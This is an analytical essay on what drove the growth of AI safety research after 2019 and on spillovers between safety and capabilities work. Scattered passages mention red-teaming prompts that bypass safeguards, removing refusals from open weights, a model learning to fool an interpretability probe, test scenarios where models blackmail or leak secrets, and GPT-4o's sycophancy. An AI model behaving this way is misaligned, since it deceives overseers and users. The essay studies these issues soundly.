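In 2022, seven years after TensorFlow's release and five after PyTorch's, safety still made up only 1.0 per cent of papers at the three conferences. Its share rose from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024, the largest proportional increase in any year. Silva's figures for those years are almost identical, at 1.5 and 4.0 per cent. About nine tenths of the safety papers in the 2026 classification date from 2024 or later.

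There was no comparable change in the frameworks at that time. PyTorch already accounted for most public paper code by mid-2022, and using it in 2024 was much like using it in 2021. The release of ChatGPT fits the timing far better. Researchers submit conference papers months before they appear, so 2024 was the first year when every paper at these conferences had been submitted after its release. Preprints appear sooner, and the number on safety had already doubled in 2023, from 427 to 890.

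Safety research was growing faster than the rest of the field before ChatGPT, though from almost nothing. Between 2019 and 2022, the annual number of safety papers rose from 9 to 48, while the number of other papers rose by 84 per cent. Frameworks may well have contributed to this growth, but it amounted to only 39 more papers in 2022 than in 2019.

AI ethics research is a useful comparison because ethics researchers could use the same frameworks and often published at the same conferences. In Silva's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, slightly less than fourfold, while safety papers grew 38-fold. Frameworks available to both groups can't easily explain so large a difference. They could explain some of it, since 38 per cent of safety papers analysed the inside of a model, compared with 2 per cent of ethics papers. But two thirds of ethics papers also relied on automated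 measurements, which good software makes easier.

The earlier model of research output also suggests that cheaper experiments did not cause all the growth from 2019 to 2026. If they had, the exponent e, which measures how strongly a field responds to lower costs, would have to be more than three times as large for safety as for everything else. Interpretability may respond unusually strongly, but it is hard to see why safety research as a whole would respond so much more than other work on neural networks.

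### Chatbots, open weights and money

ChatGPT gave safety researchers a subject that hardly anyone had studied before. Millions of people were using a system that could give harmful advice, and anyone could test it by typing. Red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, became one of the largest areas of safety research. Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models.

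Open-weight language models, which became much more capable from 2023, let outsiders do things a chat window doesn't allow, such as retraining a model or examining its activations. Their effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's because the two arrived so close together. Interpretability research offers a partial test because it requires access to a model's internals. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts papers by keyword and finds 81 on the inner workings of networks in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The count of all safety preprints rose sooner, possibly because people began by testing chatbots and took up interpretability as better open models became available.

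Open Philanthropy, long the largest donor to safety research, gave $1.2 million to technical work in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021, its highest yearly total. New researchers need a few years to train and publish, so these grants could have contributed to the growth of 2023 and 2024. Governments became major funders in 2023, when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, which was too late to have started the rise. Public concern over chatbots probably increased both government funding and the number of researchers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of funding.

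Most of the new papers also came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were, so the number without such a link rose from 4 to 804. The list of organisations is incomplete, and the search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, but correcting for this would not change the pattern. Funding earmarked for safety therefore can't directly account for most of the growth. Many university researchers with ordinary jobs and grants must have turned to safety.

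Interpretability grew with especially little earmarked money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces only about $1 million in individual grants to it, compared with $97 million for testing models, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Free tools and small open models could help explain how so many people worked on interpretability so cheaply. But the grant figure excludes spending by companies such as Anthropic on their own interpretability teams, which published much of the work that others followed.

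### Could the frameworks have had a delayed effect?

A tool can have its largest effect years after its release, when people find a new use for it. Suppose the yearly number of safety papers equals the ease of running experiments multiplied by interest in safety, and frameworks double the ease from 1 to 2. If interest rises from 10 before ChatGPT to 400 afterwards, the number of papers that frameworks add each year rises from 10 to 400.

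| Period | Papers without frameworks | Papers with frameworks | Added by frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After ChatGPT | 400 | 800 | 400 |

In this invented example, someone looking for a jump after TensorFlow's release would find only 10 extra papers a year and miss the 400 that came later. The delay is therefore good evidence that frameworks didn't trigger the growth, but it reveals little about how much the growth depended on them. By 2023, thousands of people had learned to train and modify neural networks in PyTorch and could turn to safety without learning new software, which is consistent with the large number of papers from outside the specialist organisations.

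If this is right, the kinds of safety research that need a framework should have grown most. Silva's percentages give approximate numbers for three of them.

| Kind of safety research | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 | about 770 |

Agent foundations, which needs no framework, has barely grown. This supports the idea of a delayed effect, although donors also lost interest in abstract theory once large language models became the obvious subject to study. The other two rows fit the idea less well. Interpretability depends on frameworks more than almost any other safety research, but it grew more slowly than work on attacking, testing and constraining models, some of which requires only access to a chatbot. New AI systems seem to have influenced what researchers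 studied at least as much as the available tools did.

The 2020 figures are also uncertain. In Silva's data, more than half of the safety papers that year were on interpretability and monitoring, whereas in the 2026 classification, adversarial robustness was the largest area until 2022. Each count includes around 30 safety papers a year, so classifying a few borderline papers differently is enough to change the ranking of areas.

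Frameworks may have influenced which safety questions people chose as well as how many people worked on them. They make it easy to run a model on a thousand prompts, but offer no comparable help to someone who wants to follow its users for a year. In Silva's data, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1 per cent study people and fewer than 1 per cent use evidence from deployed systems. *Brainrot* offers the informed opinion that researchers favour problems that are easy to identify and measure, partly because they need to publish.

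A delayed effect would not necessarily favour safety. Interest in building generative AI also rose sharply after ChatGPT, and the people who built it had the same tools and training as safety researchers. In the example, a field's output doubles when frameworks make its experiments twice as easy, so safety's share stays the same unless its researchers gained more from the tools than others did.

A study could look for a delayed effect by following researchers who had published on machine learning before ChatGPT. If skill with frameworks made it easier to move into safety, those who had released PyTorch code should have been more likely to publish a safety paper by 2025 than those who had not. But PyTorch users were more likely to be working on language models already, so the study would have to match researchers by topic.

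## Does safety work built on open tools also advance capabilities?

Some safety work also advances capabilities. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and findings about how networks work internally have inspired new model designs. Classifying each paper as either safety or capabilities misses such overlap. A paper on making models follow instructions would count only as safety work, although every chatbot company can use it. Safety researchers may also spend the next year studying a better language model whose paper was counted only as capabilities work.

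### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score, r. It estimates the chance that people will prefer output A to output B as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The original model then generates more outputs, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

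Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to fail for very capable systems, because people can't judge their actions well. But few researchers would work on that failure while they thought the basic method impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgements.

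Christiano accepts that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, but considers the effect small. He thought that companies would have developed it eventually, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" is that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment. The critic later pointed to the erratic Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained with the next-best alternative to RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". This comparison relies on an outsider's guess about Sydney's training. Christiano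 replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

The two were closer than they had seemed once they put numbers on the effect. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole might bring it forward by one to four. The critic considered this money three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

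These are guesses by two people, one of whom was defending his own work, and they disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. Another critic objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the work can't have helped safety much either. The same objection applies to the frameworks. Christiano answered that having something sooner matters. That is reasonable, but timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit, so the question is whether what safety researchers learned from having RLHF early was worth the time they lost.

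### Interpretability in model design

Interpretability researchers have also given network designers ideas. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several cases. The first is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used their method of tracing a network's activity back to the image to find a classifier that outperformed earlier ones on ImageNet.

The most debated case starts with Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* describes how this work inspired H3, a model design from December 2022, and its successor Hyena. Most language models use attention, which compares every word with every other, so its computation grows with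 n², where n is the text's length. H3's grows with n log n. For a text of 8,192 word pieces, n² is about 67 million and n log₂ n is about 106,000, which is 630 times smaller. The formulas ignore how long each step takes, so the actual reduction in computing time can be much smaller.

H3 was a real technical idea, but it seems to have had little effect on frontier models. Someone replying to the post, apparently the safety researcher Lawrence Chan, said that no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Designs with extra built-in structure usually perform worse than simpler ones trained with more computing power.

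A better candidate from Potts's later list is research on how language models represent word order. Researchers who studied the weaknesses of early methods found others that helped make today's very long inputs possible. But Potts calls this interpretability only "in a broad sense", which includes informal analysis of how a model behaves. Engineers with no interest in safety do such analysis all the time, so the case is weak evidence about spillover from safety research.

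*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used interpretability in training to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked a model's claims by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read the model's activations, to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Those scores served as the training reward, at about one ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini each time.

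The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from corrections that fixed the flagged claims. Results on standard benchmarks held steady. The gain could count as progress in either safety or capabilities, since people want a chatbot that makes up less both because it is safer and because it is more useful. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) raises the harder question of how often measures against hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, which nobody seems to have measured.

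Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, which wants to go much further. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model learning from text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the pirate talk. Goodfire hopes to identify each inside the model and keep only the arithmetic, which would help with alignment and let models learn from fewer examples. If this works on large models, interpretability will affect capabilities much more directly than it did through H3.

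Training a model with an interpretability technique could also weaken that technique as a safety check. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* worry that the model may eventually learn to fool the probe instead of changing its behaviour. To address this, Goodfire ran the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model, and it reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but hallucinations are much easier to check independently than a model's intentions.

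Potts finds no comparable success for safety. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed this by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's internals to find the cause.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and combined them into one capability score per model. This was a weighted average, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about 71 per cent. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's correlation:

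ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent. On every benchmark in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8% |
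| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

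For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. WMDP's strong negative correlation with capability follows almost by definition, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

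Whether a safety benchmark tracks capabilities can depend as much on how it is scored as on its subject. Suppose one model assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another assigns 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration in which lower is better, adds a term that depends on accuracy. This term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure without the extra term.

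The study is better evidence that capability research raises safety scores than that safety research raises capabilities, but it may not be strong evidence of either. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and might change with newer models.

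Later results vary with the benchmark and the number of models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among the first seven models (−0.64), but this correlation vanished with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven models produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

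Developers' choices evidently matter too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that, among the models with the most hazardous biological knowledge, some versions of Claude refused at least 90 per cent of harmful requests, while several versions of Qwen refused fewer than 40 per cent. But it also found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes that in several of them more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

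These correlations are too unstable to use for sorting research into safety and capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured by Ren and colleagues' method, is below a set limit. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when they scored models on recognising both safe and unsafe behaviour, but 0.16 when they scored only the safe cases. Whether a project qualifies could therefore depend on the scoring rule.

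### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 alarmed some safety researchers and helped prompt a debate about secrecy. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan write that a finding might advance capabilities by improving a network directly, inspiring someone else's design, or helping engineers find faults faster. They knew of only two capability papers motivated mainly by such work, but warned that interpretability might have been too weak to help anyone yet. They recommended showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

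The strongest argument for secrecy in the replies is that alignment and capabilities belong to "one tech tree", because anyone who understood a network well enough to align it could probably also build a better one. In the discussion of H3, another commenter argued that capabilities are easier to improve and have far more people working on them, so most general insights will end up advancing capabilities. This commenter wanted researchers to focus on how models represent values, which would be harder to exploit.

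However, easier progress doesn't necessarily mean that capabilities gain more from each insight. A reply to that commenter pointed out that one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, whereas a field with hardly any working methods could gain a great deal from its first good one.

Secrecy also hinders outside safety researchers more than large laboratories, because a laboratory can share findings among its own staff while outside researchers depend on what others publish. One participant quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to deep learning frameworks. TensorFlow and PyTorch became good because thousands of people used them, complained and contributed fixes, help that a secret tool doesn't get. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

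The history of TransformerLens supports this argument. Researchers outside Anthropic had little like Garcon, the company's internal tool, until Neel Nanda left and wrote TransformerLens, a public library inspired by it. No comparable harm from publishing has come to light, though companies might not disclose that a published finding had helped them. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for tools that help people inspect models, and weaker for insights into how to build or train them. This distinction is harder to apply to Goodfire's work, which uses the same probes to inspect a model and to train it.

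### What safety research gets back

Christiano's own project shows how much safety research can depend on capability research. In mid-2017, he and a colleague tried RLHF on a language model that used an older type of network, but the result didn't look promising enough to scale up. Google researchers then introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for reasons unrelated to alignment. OpenAI's safety team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

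The later experiments had similar help. Prasad and colleagues trained Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and used another Google model to check facts. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, could test models from nine developers because the benchmarks' code was public and the developers sold access to their models. One of the benchmarks ran on AISI's Inspect. Open safety software and commercial models mattered more to that study than PyTorch did.

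Better models also create more work for safety researchers. Barez and colleagues write that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do, so a new model may raise more questions than it helps answer.

### Adjusting the counts

Spillovers change the total for safety research much more than the total for capabilities research, because safety is a much smaller field. The table illustrates this using the 2026 classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, treating all papers outside safety as capabilities papers. It assumes that the average safety paper advances capabilities half as much as the average capabilities paper does, and that the average capabilities paper advances safety one twentieth as much as the average safety paper does. Both rates are invented.

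| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |
| Safety, with spillovers from other papers | 296 | 1,319 | 4.5-fold |
| Other papers | 4,950 | 11,505 | 2.3-fold |
| Other papers, with spillovers from safety | 4,974 | 11,877 | 2.4-fold |

Spillovers from safety add only 3 per cent to capabilities in 2025, and would add 6.5 per cent even if every safety paper counted in full for both fields. Spillovers from capabilities add 77 per cent to safety. Including them makes safety's growth look much slower, because much of the adjusted total comes from the rest of the field, which is growing more slowly.

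Safety still grows faster, and this doesn't depend on the particular rates. Let x be the number of safety papers per capability paper, a the rate of spillover from safety to capabilities, and b the rate in the other direction. The adjusted ratio is

(x + b) ÷ (1 + ax)

which rises whenever x does, as long as a and b stay constant and their product is less than 1. The rates may well have changed, though. Chatbots probably raised both, by giving safety researchers better models to study and companies more use for alignment training.

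An average is also misleading when one result matters far more than the rest, as RLHF may have done more for commercial AI than hundreds of ordinary papers. Time estimates are more useful in such a case. If the critic's multiplier is right, RLHF's role in ChatGPT lost safety researchers three to ten weeks. That is a real loss, but a small one compared with the years they might otherwise have waited for a working method to study.

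## What does the record suggest about releasing AI tools today?

Publishing ordinary AI software is probably still worthwhile, but it has less effect than it did in 2015, because free alternatives are plentiful and AI can write much of what is missing. Publishing the weights of a strong model has much larger effects, both good and bad, and the history of frameworks is a poor guide to them. The most useful evidence comes from PyTorch's move to a foundation in 2022 and Meta's release of the language model LLaMA in 2023. Nobody has measured whether either event helped safety research more than capability research, so any advice drawn from them is partly guesswork.

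### What people still lack

A newcomer to deep learning in 2015 lacked good software above all. Today the missing input depends on the work.

| What a developer might release | Who lacks it | Free substitutes | What is usually scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and reinforcement-learning libraries | teams training on thousands of chips | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM | computing power and good training tasks |
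| Fast inference software, which runs trained models | users of unusual chips or very new model designs | vLLM | chips |
| Agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through long tasks | few people who can program | an AI model can write a simple version | a capable model |
| Evaluation tools | small teams and governments new to testing | Inspect | good tests and access to models |
| Interpretability tools | outsiders studying large models | TransformerLens, NNsight, Captum | weights, and chips to run them |
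| Open weights | nearly everyone outside the leading laboratories | weaker open models | the model itself |

These entries are judgements and have exceptions. A company that trains on thousands of chips may own software that no free library matches, but few outsiders have enough chips to use it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also needs tasks that a program can mark, and a free library does not supply them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm.

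Inference and agent software make an existing model cheaper to run or more useful, so they give the most help to whoever has the best model. Evaluation software also helps outsiders if they have a test worth running and permission from the company that owns the model.

### Who controls a free tool

Anyone could already use, copy and change PyTorch before September 2022, but Meta controlled the project's direction. The move to a foundation that month did not change the licence, but it gave other companies seats on a governing board, starting with NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses this change to study the effect of control separately from the effect of access.

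They expected control to matter most to chip makers. A chip maker spends heavily on making PyTorch run well on its chips, and would lose that investment if Meta dropped support for those chips. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that only builds an app with PyTorch faces less risk, because it uses commands that all users share and that Meta was unlikely to change much.

Yue and Nagle identified 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. Of these, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies, while most of the rest had no known employer. The researchers recorded whether each person contributed in each month, and compared the change among company employees with the change among everyone else. Their estimates imply these averages:

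| Contributors | Active in a given month, April 2020 to March 2022 | Active in a given month, October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers only | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Other companies, without chip makers | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that participation rose by 25.7 per cent among outside companies and 47.1 per cent among chip makers, but both percentages use the later rate as the base. Measured from the earlier rate, as is usual, participation rose by about 35 per cent among outside companies and roughly doubled among chip makers.

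The result for chip makers is also more reliable than the result for all outside companies together. Chip makers' participation rose by 9.4 percentage points more than that of people without a known company (standard error 2.6). For all outside companies, the difference was 3.1 points (standard error 2.0), which is not statistically significant.

ChatGPT appeared two months after the foundation and could have given chip makers another reason to work on PyTorch. Yue and Nagle reply that chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow. That is only a partial answer, since a chip maker hoping to sell to builders of language models would favour PyTorch, which most researchers used. The timing is more persuasive, because chip makers had become more active between April and September 2022, when some companies already knew about the planned foundation but ChatGPT was not yet public. NVIDIA,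 which had contributed for years, was the only chip maker whose contributions did not increase.

Meta's participation rose during those months of preparation and dropped sharply after the announcement. It ended close to its earlier level, so whether it fell overall depends on the starting point. With one year of earlier data instead of two, the fall is statistically significant. Yue and Nagle conclude that the project's net gain in contributors was very small, because sharing control encouraged chip makers to invest but gave Meta less reason to. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which runs the PyTorch Foundation, but this conclusion is not very favorable to the funder.

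A free licence determines who may use a tool, but not who will invest in it. When PyTorch works well on more kinds of chips, fewer people depend on NVIDIA, which helps deep learning spread even if the number of contributors barely changes.

Safety researchers who use a published library can keep their copy whatever its owner decides. That puts them in much the same position as the app companies, whose participation the new board did not increase. Researchers who study a closed model through a company's online service are in the chip makers' position, because the company can withdraw the model after they have built a project around it. These researchers have more reason to want a say in the terms of access, or a promise that the model will remain available.

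### What researchers did after LLaMA's release

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA under a non-commercial licence. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, asked whether this led to more research or only let people replace an older open model with a better one. A replacement improves everyone's starting point once, but extra research could keep speeding up progress.

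Habibi's difference-in-differences study followed about 6,400 people who had written code for papers on language models, excluding Meta's employees, and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi measured each person's weekly GitHub activity against that person's own average before the release.

The language-model researchers were less active in the first week, possibly because they were trying out LLaMA. Their activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. It rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the other group, depending on the period and the method.

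These are averages of individual percentages, so people who had contributed little before can raise them sharply. Suppose one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 4 while another stays at 40. The average increase is 150 per cent, but their combined output rises only from 41 to 44, or 7 per cent. Habibi also reports an increase of 0.78 contributions per person per week, and 1.133 from another model of the raw counts. If 1.133 is a ratio, as seems likely given the 0.78, total activity rose by about 13 per cent.

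Habibi warns against strong causal claims. The data do not show who used LLaMA, the release came during a rush of interest in language models, and the language-model researchers' activity was already rising moderately. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA's release. When Habibi ended the analysis on 13 March, the increase was smaller but still statistically significant.

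The comparison group, people working on unrelated software, is a bigger problem than GPT-4. They had no particular reason to be busier in spring 2023, so the estimated effect of LLaMA also includes the effect of anything else that energised language-model researchers at the time, including ChatGPT. A better comparison group would be language-model researchers whom LLaMA could not help much, such as those studying languages it handled badly.

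Contributions to public code rose among academics, but not significantly among researchers in industry. This may be because open weights matter most to people without a strong model of their own, though companies may also have kept their new work private. Habibi did not separate safety projects from the rest, but someone could do this by classifying the papers attached to the code.

### Why weights are different

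Published weights can save an outsider far more money than a framework can, because they already contain an ability that a framework only makes easier to create. Suppose an outsider wants a language model for a particular job and would need $20 million of computing to train it from scratch, $50,000 of programming, and $5,000 of computing to adapt it. A framework that saves $45,000 of the programming would cut the total by about 0.2 per cent, while published weights would cut it by more than 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but Habibi puts the cost of computing for the best models in the tens of millions of dollars.

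Adapting the weights can also bring an outsider close to the frontier on a narrow task. GPT-4 was far better than LLaMA at mathematics and programming. But according to their developers, the LLaMA-based model MathCoder came close to GPT-4 on a set of mathematics problems, and another, WizardCoder, slightly beat it on a programming test. The same cheap retraining could stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Safety researchers need to study that possibility, and open weights let them do so, but open weights also let anyone else remove the refusals.

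Users can improve software more easily than model weights. A PyTorch user's correction reaches everyone who installs the next version. Someone who finds a fault in a published model can retrain a copy, but few organisations can afford to train its successor. The developer cannot repair or recall copies that people have already downloaded. PyTorch's success with outside contributors is therefore weak evidence that publishing a model will make it safer.

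Developers usually decide whether to publish for commercial reasons. Habibi examined 86 language models and found that a 10-point lead over the best open model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage-point lower chance of publication. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other developers, though Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies. Published models therefore tend not to have a large lead, which suggests that releasing them spreads existing abilities more than it advances the frontier. That pattern may have weakened since then, as Chinese companies began to publish stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1.

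### Software that AI agents can rebuild

Outsiders used to need months of skilled labour to build their own version of a secret program. AI agents have greatly reduced that labour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the evaluator METR's latest estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and public models reach up to 27 hours on harder new tasks with checkable answers.

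A pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested work much closer to framework development. People had eight hours to speed up a script for adapting a model, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The experiment covered one task and compared two AI models, so it does not measure how much time either one saves over working without AI.

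AI can also recover source code that a company never published. Companies normally ship programs in compiled form, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Matching decompilation aims to produce source code that compiles into exactly the same file. Volunteers used to spend years doing this for a single video game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site for such projects, decided to close in October 2026 because, in its administrator's view, AI had made the work so easy that it "broke" the community. Mostly functional AI-written copies of Adobe's programs and Microsoft Office appeared in the same month.

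Other results from that autumn suggest the same. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Apple's Finder and the messaging program Slack, and added a feature to Slack. In OpenAI's tests of how well its models understand compiled programs without the source code, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the challenges on one attempt, compared with 55.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

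An agent does this well because it can compare its version with the original, change something and try again for hours without a person checking the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls this having an answer key. An agent copying a deep learning framework has several answer keys, since it can check a derivative by changing a weight slightly, as in the one-weight example, compare its results with PyTorch's, and time both programs. If Google were deciding today whether to release TensorFlow, keeping it secret would probably achieve very little.

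These cases have limits as evidence. TechSpot points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the rebuilt games, and AI mostly finished the last part. The people who rebuilt Slack had a copy of Slack to compare their work with, but outsiders have no such copy of a training system that a laboratory runs only on its own computers. The laboratory can also keep secret the choices that are expensive to check, such as which mixture of data works best in a very large training run.

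The real delay from secrecy is

min(d, r)

where d is how long the owner withholds the tool and r is how long others take to replace it. If a company keeps a library private for 12 months but outsiders can rebuild it in one, the delay is one month. If the rebuild would take 24 months, the full 12 count. AI agents reduce r sharply for most software. They reduce it much less for a large model's weights, because training a replacement still takes a great deal of computing power.

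The rate at which r is falling is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor also applies to the newest models, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

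Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google published data on how their own staff use AI, and the tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time were shorter than METR-based projections implied, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the lag would lengthen each month. Everyday research is messier than a benchmark and often lacks an answer key, but rebuilding a framework has one, so Naam's objection is weaker there than for research as a whole.

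Some safety work also lacks correct answers to check against. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents may therefore replace a missing training library well before they can replace a person who knows what a safety test should measure. If so, cheap AI labour will help capability research more than the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. Other parts of safety research, such as finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards, are easy to check and should benefit too.

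### What laboratories and governments have chosen

AI labs now share many of their ordinary tools, but several keep their best models and most valuable know-how private. Companies have also put important software, such as vLLM and DeepSpeed, under the shared control of the PyTorch Foundation.

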